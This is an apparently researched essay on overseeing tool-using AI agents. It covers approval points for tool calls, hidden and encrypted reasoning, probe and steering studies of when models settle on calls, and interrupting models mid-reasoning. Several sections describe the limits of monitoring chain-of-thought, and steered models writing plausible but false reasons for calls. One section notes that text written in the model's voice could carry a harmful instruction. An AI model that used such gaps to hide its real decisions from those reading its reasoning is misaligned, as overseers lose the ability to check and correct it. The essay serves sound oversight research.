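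Tools that run on the provider's servers usually give the developer no such chance to hold a call. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a separate label for these calls, whose results normally follow in the same response. An application that streams the response can show the terms of a search as they are generated, but it gets no turn in which to approve the search.

In two situations, a server call can reach the developer before it runs. Claude may request it together with one of the developer's own tools, or the interface may pause a long turn and return a response that ends with the call still waiting. Neither makes a good approval step, because the developer doesn't choose when it happens and the waiting call runs at the start of the next request. If the developer removes the tool to prevent this, the request fails with an error, so the only options are to let the call run or abandon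 the turn.

Developers can set some limits in advance, such as which web domains Claude may visit and how many searches it may make. These limits may be enough for most of Anthropic's server tools, which search, fetch pages or run code in a sandbox, but they would be much less adequate for a tool that sent emails.

### One script, many calls

A model can also write a program that makes several calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees stayed within their expense budgets. With ordinary calls, the model would need 20 rounds and would read thousands of expense items. Instead, it can write one Python script that looks up all 20 employees and returns only those who overspent. The script runs on Anthropic's servers.

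The script still halts whenever it reaches a tool that the developer's software must run. The developer then receives a tool call with a note identifying the script that made it. The first such call comes with the full code, so a reviewer can read the agent's plan for the later calls, which is more exact in code than in a thought.

The model, though, writes nothing between the calls and never reads the intermediate results. In another of Anthropic's examples, a script checks the size of a file, then reads the whole file if it is small and a summary if it is large. The model made this decision by writing a rule before it knew the file's size, and the script applied the rule later. If the file were unusual in a way the rule didn't cover, no one would reconsider the decision unless a person or the developer's software intervened at the next pause.

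Such a person would have to act quickly, because the script receives a timeout error after about four minutes without a result. Silence therefore counts as refusal, whereas at level 6 on the old scale of automation it counts as approval. The refusal may not last long, though, because Claude typically tries the call again.

Both companies advise against scripts where approval matters. Anthropic says scripts are a poor fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends ordinary calls by default for writing data and for sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". It also tells developers to check permissions for each call, even when a script makes it. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, developers can require approval, and the script then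 pauses until they give it. One script can therefore make many calls and still have each one approved, if developers build in the approval step.

### Whether the thinking before a call matters

Earlier experiments with prompted models had mixed results on whether the content of a thought affects the action after it. The *PRIOR* study examines how the reasoning in training records affects the way a trained model later uses tools.

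Hu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads text and images, and gave it a tool for zooming into images and another for running Python. They built three training sets of roughly equal total length, each with 2,000 records. In every set, 500 records used no tools. The other 1,500 each contained one tool call in the "Low" set, two or three in "Medium", and at least four in "High". They trained a separate copy of the model to imitate each set, then gave every copy the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only a correct final answer.

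| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning before each call in the training records | 623 tokens | 302 tokens | 161 tokens |
| Test questions on which the final model used a tool | 75.0% | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| Final accuracy with tools available | 67.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% |

The model that had imitated the most calls almost stopped making them. Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model of training. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, D the accuracy of attempts without tools, and A the overall accuracy. Let R be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If training changes the probability p of each attempt at the rate (R − A)p, then adding up the attempts that use tools gives

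dI/dt = I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The second step follows because A = IC + (1 − I)D. Tool use grows if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and shrinks if they succeed less often. It can shrink even as the model gets better at using tools. The High model fits this account, since before reinforcement learning it scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without. The equation also helps locate the decision to call a tool, because the training reward shaped the assumptions about drawbacks and values behind that decision long before the model wrote any thought about the question.

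The authors suspected that the calls in the High set were poor because so little reasoning came before each one. To test this, they cut the set to 320 records, keeping 80 that used no tools and the 240 tool-using records with the longest average reasoning before a call, ranked separately for each tool. They repeated these records to keep the amount of training similar. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, but the average gain over three runs with different random seeds was 2.1 points.

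Part of this gain had little to do with reasoning. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, numbers of calls and total lengths reached 68.4%, which recovers about three-fifths of the improvement in the main run. The remaining 1.4 points are not much larger than the High model's standard deviation between seeds, which was 1.1 points. Selecting records by total reasoning instead of average reasoning before each call gave only 65.2%.

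A more direct test kept the questions and calls the same but deleted middle sentences from the reasoning before each call. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%. However, the model trained on the shortened records for twice as many passes to keep the total amount of reasoning similar, so it also saw everything else in them twice as often. The result supports the idea that the reasoning matters, but the repetition could have contributed to the drop.

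Hu and colleagues also had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judge samples of the calls. The model trained on the longer reasoning used the output of its Python code correctly more often, 71.3% of the time against 41.9% on one set of mathematical questions and 84.2% against 58.5% on another. It also chose suitable tools and inputs more often. Its first call was justified more often on one set of questions and less often on the other. The added reasoning seems to have helped the model make calls and use their results more than it helped the model decide whether to make a call.

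Hu and colleagues also report that access to tools raised the filtered model's accuracy by 1.2 points overall and by 1.0 point on questions about charts. But the model used a tool on only 0.6% of the chart questions, so tool use can't account for the whole gain on those questions. The two conditions also had different instructions, which may explain some of the gain.

These results all come from models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters answering questions about images, and the length of reasoning is only a rough measure of its quality. The study changed the reasoning in training records, so it can't show whether the words before a call determine that call in a running agent. It does give some reason to think that reasoning before each call helps trained models, and therefore that their supervisors might benefit from reading it.

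### Who can read and change the thinking

Outsiders can't read the full reasoning of the leading commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its complete thinking to the developer, but Claude 4 returned a summary. Many newer Claude models return an empty thinking block unless the developer asks for a summary, which a separate model writes. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the original. Asking several recent Claude models to write out their internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning.

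The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool result. Each Claude thinking block carries a "signature", which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's software must return the block unchanged along with the result, and Anthropic's servers decrypt the reasoning for the model. If a developer writes a new thought into an empty block, the interface ignores the added text. OpenAI passes encrypted reasoning in much the same way.

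In 2026 Anthropic extended the protection to the text that comes before the thinking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed since Claude produced it, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected thinking removed. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Anthropic introduced it to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs. Without the check, a user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

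This may help prevent distillation, but it rules out the thought editing that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2022. A developer who disagrees with Claude's reasoning can still refuse the next call, return an error instead of a result, or add a new instruction. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a way to send corrections while the model is working, but these are also added to the conversation and don't change the hidden reasoning.

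Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't have this restriction. Whoever runs one can read every token, stop the model after any of them, change the text and let it continue, although it may not continue sensibly. That access allowed Hu and colleagues to count the reasoning tokens before each call at the start and end of reinforcement learning. A company could use an open-weight model to build an agent that waits for a person to check its analysis before it decides. With Claude or GPT-6, the company could at most ask the model to write an analysis as ordinary output and stop there, without knowing how well that text matched the hidden reasoning.

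Training models to use tools has thus sharpened the line between decision and action, which is now labelled and where the model stops by default. The line between analysis and decision was never marked, and the leading developers now hide that part of the process from outsiders. A reviewer can still hold back a call that the developer's own software runs, but has less to judge it by: the call itself and, at best, another model's summary of the reasons for it.

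## When a model settles on a tool call: evidence from inside the network

The text of an agent's run doesn't show where analysis ends and decision begins, but there might still be a line between them inside the model. A model does a large calculation for every token, and anyone running an open-weight model can record the intermediate results. In 2026 several groups used such recordings to find out when a model settles on an action. Two reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found the choice in place before the model had written any reasoning, and the other found almost no trace of it until the reasoning was nearly over.

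The answer matters to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its thoughts. If the model chooses a tool call while writing its thoughts, a careful reader might catch a bad call before the model has settled on it. That isn't possible if the model chooses before it writes them.

### Probes, AUROC and steering

A language model consists of layers. For each token it reads or writes, every layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from one of these lists. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

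p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations and w the list of weights. Researchers fit the weights on runs whose outcome they know, such as whether the model went on to call a tool, and then test the probe on other runs. Because the formula is simple, accurate predictions suggest that the information was already accessible in the activations rather than computed by the probe.

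The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in a tool call than to a randomly chosen run that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the predictions were right.

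A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for influence, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does, which is called steering. They average the activations over runs that ended in a call (μ₊), average them over runs that didn't (μ₋), and take the difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋. During a new run they add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv

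A positive α pushes the model towards a call and a negative α pushes it away.

### A choice that shows before the first thought

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a reasoning model decides before or after it thinks. They mainly studied two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of prompts. The first came from the benchmark When2Call, where each prompt contains a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the tools can't help. The second set combined two parts of the tool-calling benchmark BFCL, one where a tool fits the request and one where none does.

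They let each model reason and act, noted whether it called a tool, and trained separate probes to predict this at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. At the earliest position, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did.

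Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode their choice before they deliberate in text. They suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. The dip could also occur because a model often begins its reasoning by restating the request, and its activations at that point may mostly concern the next few words. Reasoning may also still affect the choice. The early and late predictions disagree in up to a fifth of cases, and a supervisor would want to know about these because the model may have changed its choice. With a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the early probes also scored well but agreed less often with the final ones.

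### Reasons for a choice the model was pushed into

The same group then steered the models, using 100 new examples for each model, benchmark and direction. They report that the share of decisions flipped ranged from 7% to 79% overall. The table shows the results at the strongest setting, with the models reasoning before they acted.

| Model and benchmark | Calls turned into no call | No call turned into a call |
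|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it used a larger multiple of the vector. As a control, the group steered with a vector for an unrelated true-or-false judgement, and this flipped nothing.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available is set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that it can't play music with this tool and tells the user so. With steering, it identifies the same mismatch but makes the call after reasoning that the user may want the song, that the function is set_volume, and "so the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

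To measure how common such reasoning was, the study had two other language models compare each steered response with the unsteered one and sort it into one of six categories. Both judges agreed on the category for 161 flips towards a call, of which 156 either relied on invented facts or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. In 61 of 88 flips away from a call, the judges instead mainly saw extra hedging or wavering. In one of these, a user wants a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the steered model keeps reconsidering whether the city needs a state after it, then asks for more details.

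These results show that a model can write plausible reasons for a choice without mentioning its real cause. They are weaker evidence about ordinary runs. When no available tool fits the request, any argument for calling one must include a bad reason, so some of the invented support that the judges found was built into the test.

The steering also doesn't show that the early state fixed the outcome. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it throughout the reasoning and up to the call itself. Steering also changed Qwen3-4B's decision less often with reasoning turned off. On When2Call, it induced calls in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it. If the model had already settled its choice before reasoning, removing the reasoning should have made little difference. More likely, the steering works partly through the reasoning.

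### A choice that shows only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. This decision has the same form as deciding whether to call a tool, since the model either acts or holds back. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning and then produced one of two symbols.

They compared their probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words of the conversation. The baseline scored 0.631, and the probe did hardly better just before the reasoning, at 0.664. It still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, but reached 0.976 at the end. This suggests that the choice became readable somewhere in the last quarter of the reasoning.

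They also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the choice. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model towards speaking, as it almost always does when it doesn't reason at all. The gap of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of what the content of the first half contributed than either figure alone. That effect is modest, and it comes from the model's own reasoning during a run, whereas the placebo thoughts of 2024 were in the examples in the prompt.

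The study's timing result rests on only 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning. By the last position the model may already have written that it should stay quiet, so the probe could be picking up that written conclusion. Most tests used short reconstructed scenes, but in full conversations Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

### Why the two studies disagree

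Differences between the models are an unlikely explanation, since two of the three belong to the same family and all are of similar size. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-8B to answer without reasoning, and a probe on the prompt predicted that version's choice with an AUROC of 0.997. The network can clearly hold a choice that early if training encourages it. Developers train models heavily to call tools, and probably much less to judge when to join a group conversation, so the models may have a response almost ready by the time they finish reading a tool prompt.

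The tasks differ more. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a tool fits a request, and if the list of tools is empty, there is nothing to call. Choosing when to speak is much harder, and Qwen3-8B was poor at it even after reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows how much the task can matter when the models stay the same. Boppana, Ma and colleagues probed two far larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion, for their answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions that mostly need recall, the final answer was often readable from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started low and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

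Esakkiraja and colleagues' lack of a text-only baseline may matter as much. Without one, nobody can tell how much of their early score a classifier could have obtained from the words of the prompt. This doubt is especially strong for BFCL because its two kinds of case come from different collections, which may differ in style as well as in whether a tool fits. Mendi and Bent had the same problem when they mixed different kinds of conversation, which made their early scores too high. When they compared only similar conversations, the scores fell close to the text baseline. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a text-only baseline is the control that probing studies most often leave out.

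The task and the missing baseline together could explain most of the conflict. A fairly simple experiment would settle whether they do by repeating the tool-calling study with a text-only baseline and comparing prompts that offer similar tools and differ only in whether the request fits them.

### Needing a tool and calling one

Other studies separate whether the model needs a tool from whether it will call one, either of which a probe might detect. Need belongs to analysis under the test of costs and values, because it is a fact about what the model can do unaided, while calling is a decision.

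*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of up to 70 billion parameters on a range of tasks without tools, and counted a tool as necessary wherever the model failed. Probes on the prompt predicted this need with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The models nevertheless called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it should have managed alone. A probe for need would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether the model was about to call a tool.

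In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters needed a tool with when they called one. They counted a tool as necessary if a model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' tool calls didn't match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called a calculator it didn't need on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call one it needed on 39%.

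The researchers trained one probe to detect whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked reasonably well on arithmetic, but in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word, their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. In most of the mismatches between need and action, the first probe had identified the need correctly and the model acted otherwise. When the researchers forced Qwen3-8B to follow that probe, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

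Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to separating analysis from decision. But the two kinds of information it separates can be read at the same token, so there is no interval between them in which a person could act. The right angle is also less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in Qwen3-8B. They ran the model without reasoning, so that its first token was either the special marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary answer. They then built pairs of coding prompts that differed by one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast.

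They computed a steering vector from 300 pairs, at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. Adding it to new "discuss" prompts always produced a tool call, and subtracting it from "write" prompts always prevented one. The same vector worked on prompts about web searches, database queries and emails after they adjusted its length. Its effect was weaker in long simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it induced calls on 70% of the turns that would have been text and suppressed 36.7% of the calls. They found similar vectors in seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

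The vector mostly reflected the suppression of tool calls. With a neutral request, the surrounding instructions already produced an average call probability of 0.85. Words such as "discuss" activated features that lowered it to 0.004. Removing the template that shows the model how to format a call almost eliminated calls. Whoever wrote the template had therefore unknowingly biased each decision toward a call before any user made a request.

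In this setup, the signal for a tool call grows mainly over four layers while the model computes a single token. Any weighing in those layers produces no text, so the first thing a supervisor could see is the call itself.

### Why a decodable choice may not be settled

A model's choice is decodable if something in its activations predicts it, but it is settled only if the model would take the same action however the rest of its reasoning went. A probe can therefore predict a choice that isn't settled. Similarly, on a day of heavy rain, it is easy to predict that most people leaving a building will put up an umbrella, including those who haven't looked outside yet. The prediction works because of the rain, and it doesn't show that anyone has made up their mind.

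This matters most for probes placed before the first thought. Randomness enters when the model picks tokens, so until it has picked one, its activations are effectively the same on every run of the same prompt. An early probe can distinguish between prompts, but if a prompt leads to a call in half of its runs, the probe has to give all of that prompt's runs the same score.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this into a formula. Let λ be the share of the compared pairs in which both runs come from the same prompt. Then

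AUROC (pooled) = λ · AUROC (within prompts) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (between prompts)

A score that depends only on the prompt gives a tie on every pair of runs from the same prompt, so its within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5. If each prompt appears only once, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC compares only runs from different prompts. The pooled AUROC can then be very high even if the score contains no information about how a particular run is going.

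Bulut tested this on mathematics problems, where other researchers had reported that a model's success can be predicted from its first few tokens of reasoning. A close reconstruction of one such probe scored 0.849 after four tokens when all the problems were pooled, but only 0.496, no better than guessing, when it compared attempts at the same problem. On 192,000 runs of DeepSeek-R1, a measure of each problem's difficulty scored 0.873 without using the reasoning. Success at mathematics isn't the same as choosing a tool, but a probe for tool calls could also score well by separating easy prompts from hard ones. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of this, since the need for a tool was easier to read in arithmetic, where long expressions look difficult, than in factual questions, where difficulty rarely shows in the wording.

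Late probes have a different weakness, which is that they may only pick up the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and placed probes just before the reasoning mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the candidate about to be named was right 96.6% of the time. A probe for the model's eventual answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In an exploratory test, they swapped in activations from just before a different candidate's name. This changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%.

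The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions. Han and colleagues could read the model's final answer much better than the next option it would mention, and could often do so before it had mentioned any. The reason is unclear because both the tasks and the probes differed from those in the first experiment. A high score just before a tool call could therefore reflect either a settled choice or the opening word of the call, and distinguishing the two requires a further test.

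A more direct test would be to restart the model many times from the same point in its reasoning and count how often it takes each action. If 99 runs out of 100 end in the same call, the choice is settled for practical purposes, even if the call was easy to predict from the prompt. Many of the easy prompts in the tool-calling study may be like this. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by measuring the probability of each answer after every step of reasoning. They found that reasoning models often shift to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. This looks like a moment of decision, but the study measured answers to questions, not tool calls.

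The studies of tool calls also look at a very narrow choice. An agent at work calls one tool after another, so its supervisor seldom needs to predict whether it will call one, but does need to know which command it will run and on which folder. None of these probes was designed to predict the command or the folder. The models are also small, so the results are hard to extrapolate to the leading ones. Boppana and colleagues found that answers were readable earlier in a very large model than in small ones, which suggests that larger models choose earlier. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests the opposite, because success became harder to predict from the prompt as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer.

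### What a reader of the thoughts can catch

The prompt may make an obvious tool call nearly certain before the agent writes any reasoning, while the choice of a harder call may appear only in the last few lines before it. The text doesn't reliably show which of these is happening, so a person reading it to find the moment of decision may look in the wrong place. When Boppana and colleagues had another language model read the reasoning on easy questions, it could identify the answer only well after the probe could. A person would probably do no better, and with the leading commercial models would have only a summary to read.

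The thoughts can still help a reader judge a call, even if they played no part in causing it. Anyone who read the "Baby Shark" reasoning would notice that turning up the volume doesn't play a song. An invented fact, or an obstacle mentioned and then ignored, is a good reason to check what follows more closely. Sensible-sounding thoughts are much weaker evidence that a call is safe. In 23 of the 88 flips away from a call, the steered model produced a fluent argument for its new choice, with no sign of conflict in the text.

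A reader can stop a bad tool call without knowing when the model settled on it, because the harness can hold the finished call before it runs.

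## Interrupting a model in the middle of its reasoning

By the time a harness holds a finished tool call, the model may have spent minutes reasoning from a mistaken assumption. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can step in sooner by stopping it after any token and adding text. It is less clear that the model will make good use of what was added. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*

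### Cutting the reasoning at a chosen point

The researchers first let a model M answer a question q normally, which gives them its full reasoning r and its answer a. They then keep only the first part of that reasoning, add an interruption i, and have the model continue from there:

M(q) → (r, a)

M(q, r₍:X₎, i) → (r′, a′)

Here r₍:X₎ is the part of the reasoning that is kept, and X is its share of the full length, so at X = 0.3 the interruption comes 30% of the way through. The model then writes new reasoning r′ and a new answer a′. The interruptions came at X = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A real user couldn't time an interruption this precisely, because nobody knows how long the reasoning will be until it has finished.

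The main tests used three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The mathematics questions ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) through a harder set (MATH-500) to AIME, a difficult American competition. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench.

Wu and colleagues interrupted the models in three ways. In a hard interrupt, they closed the reasoning block, so the model had to answer at once. In a speedup request, they asked for an answer soon but let the model go on reasoning. In an update, they changed the question.

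### Asking for the answer early

Accuracy after a hard interrupt was mostly higher the later the cut came. The project page for *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* reports that it didn't drop much even with a cut halfway through. But the models often kept reasoning after the interrupt, so these results may overstate how well stopping a model early works. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, early cuts sometimes produced answers up to ten times as long as usual because the model continued reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage.

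A stricter version of the interruption started the answer for the model, for instance by opening the box that holds a mathematical result. This shortened the mathematics answers and made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming answers, where the models went on reasoning in code comments, the notes that a computer ignores when it runs a program. One printed program contains a very long series of comments, including "So I'm stuck again," about which roads in a network are critical.

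The marker that closes the reasoning block is the closest thing in the text to a label for the end of analysis, but inserting it early didn't end the analysis. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, even answered before doing the analysis. The question was how old Caroline is if she is three times older than Ben, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Chris is 4. Forced to answer early, the model gave 12. It then wrote out an explanation and arrived at the correct answer, 24, but software that acted on the first answer would have used the wrong one.

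Asking the model to speed up did little harm on easy questions but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on harder ones. The usual cause was "panic", defined as the model ending its reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context limit. When the request came 30% of the way through the reasoning, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. The table shows how often panic occurred in GPT-OSS-20B.

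| Reasoning completed before the request | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

A larger model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases in a comparison where the 20B version did so in 30.7%.

In one of the printed failures, a lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and was checking the count when the request arrived. It wrote, correctly, that it had everything it needed. But it rushed the last step, dividing 1/210 by 115/210 and getting 1/105 instead of 1/115.

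### Changing the question partway through

To create the updates, Wu and colleagues altered existing problems and wrote corrections that restored the originals. GPT-5 drafted most of these and the researchers checked every one, producing a set of 1,401 problems. A model might have passed by remembering the original answer, so they also tested the models on the altered problems without the corrections, and the models almost never gave the original answer.

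One GSM8K problem asks how long groups of students take to go through an escape room. In the altered version, the top 12 students from each of four grades take part, six at a time, and each group takes 45 minutes. The update changes this to 10 students per grade, eight at a time.

| Step | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 × 12 = 48 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Groups | 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 40 ÷ 8 = 5 |
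| Total time | 8 × 45 = 360 minutes | 5 × 45 = 225 minutes |

Suppose the update arrives 30% of the way through, when the model has only counted the 48 students. It can replace that number and continue with the remaining steps. At 90%, it has probably reached 360 minutes and may have checked that result twice. The update contains everything needed to solve the problem from scratch in either case, but at 90% the model's context also contains a finished argument for the wrong answer.

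Late updates did more damage, lowering accuracy by up to 60%. When the interruption came 30% of the way through the reasoning, about 80% of the errors came from "self-doubt", the paper's term for when the model questions the update and returns to its earlier reasoning. In one example, an update corrects the range of possible scores in a contest from 0–y to 1–y. The model quotes the correction, objects that the original problem said 0, and goes back and forth between the two. Self-doubt occurred even though the initial instructions had warned that updates might come. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, and rare in GPT-OSS.

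GPT-5 classified the errors, and its labels matched human judgement in 88% of 50 sampled cases, so the 80% figure is probably about right. But one of the printed examples is unconvincing. It pairs a question about colouring an octagon with reasoning about colouring a grid, and the answer it presents as wrong, 82, is correct for the grid puzzle.

Some doubt about inserted text is useful. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often express doubt just after someone alters their reasoning, then return to their normal level within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in runs that ended with the right answer. A model that accepted every insertion would have no protection against bad ones, so a model with that protection may also resist some genuine corrections.

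### A repair in the model's own voice

Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by surrounding the update with a few sentences written as if by the model. The sentences state that an update has arrived, that the model has verified that it comes from the user, and that the model now needs to revise its reasoning.

The added text eliminated self-doubt on GSM8K and MATH-500. Qwen3 on GSM8K and GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench did best, keeping about 95% of their uninterrupted accuracy. AIME scores still had much room for improvement, Qwen3 remained fragile on programming problems, and late updates still reduced accuracy. A paraphrase of the added text worked about as well, so the effect doesn't depend on exact wording. Continuing after an update usually took less reasoning in total than starting again.

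One problem with the repair is that the model hasn't verified anything. Whoever controls the context writes the added sentence, and could just as easily attach it to a harmful instruction. Sending the update as an ordinary user message avoids writing the model's reasoning for it. This worked slightly less well than the added text but better than a bare update, although Qwen3 and Magistral often broke the required format.

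These experiments used single questions without tools, so nothing irreversible could happen before the interruption. But an agent may already have changed a file by the time a correction arrives. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) addresses part of this gap by interrupting web agents between actions.

Since the leading commercial models don't allow such insertions, Wu and colleagues instead turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write its thinking as ordinary output. All three kinds of failure appeared, but the model was much less capable in this setup, so the result is only weak evidence of how it behaves when reasoning normally.

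### Models and products that accept messages while working

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) changes how existing models run so that they can think, write a response and receive new input at the same time. A model gets the order of its tokens only from position information attached to them, so software can present the same tokens in one order for thinking and in another for writing, without retraining the model.

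To test late information, they had GPT-5 split MATH-500 problems into two parts, the second of which supplied a missing fact or corrected an error. They inserted the second part at a paragraph break in the reasoning. When it arrived early, the models were almost as accurate as when they had the whole problem from the start, but accuracy fell as the delay grew. The drop was larger on another set of problems, which arrived in five or six pieces on average. The disadvantage of late information therefore isn't specific to Wu and colleagues' method of inserting it.

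Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model trained from scratch for live conversation. It alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. Its average delay in taking a turn was 0.40 seconds, against 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for the competing systems. On a test that includes user interruptions, it scored 77.8, against 54.3 for the best competitor. However, it passes longer reasoning and tool use to a second model running in the background. These scores show that the first model handles interruptions well in conversation, but not whether a correction changes a long piece of reasoning already under way in the second.

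OpenAI has added a more limited feature to its main models. In the example in OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, GPT-6 Astra is drafting a project plan when the user adds that one developer should be able to finish the project in two weeks. The server queues this message until it has completed the current item of output and any work by tools on OpenAI's own servers, then starts a new response that includes the message. So the user can write at any moment, but the model receives the message only between items. Steering doesn't undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. If a tool call is waiting for approval, the message waits too, so a user who wants to prevent that call has to refuse it separately.

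Other products use similar words for different ways of handling interruptions, so someone who types "stop, wrong folder" needs to know which one applies. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes messages that go straight into the agent's current turn. According to *Steering queue*, the documentation for the agent OpenClaw, the software checks for messages only at the boundaries of the model's output and never interrupts a running tool call. A user who tried the "Steer" feature in OpenAI's Codex app reported in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* that the message took effect only after the current turn finished.

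Little public data shows how well the commercial features work. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button meant mainly for slow tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a version in which ChatGPT first outlines its plan so that the user can correct it. Neither gives a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that earlier models sometimes mistook a steering message for a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra handles this better.

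*EchoChain* (2026), a benchmark for spoken conversation, lists the same failure as one of three types. In another type, the assistant acknowledges the new information and then ignores it, so an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a correction has worked. For example, one assistant accepted that the user had to limit caffeine, then recommended a drink containing it.

### Looking for the end of a stage

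A model can be interrupted after any token, but that doesn't mean a stage ends there. If the reasoning had natural boundaries, we might expect an interruption at one of them to do less harm than one in mid-thought. Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics by moving each hard interrupt and update to the nearest paragraph end. The results were much the same as for arbitrary cuts. The test gives no sign that paragraph breaks mark stage boundaries, though they may be a poor guide to where a thought ends.

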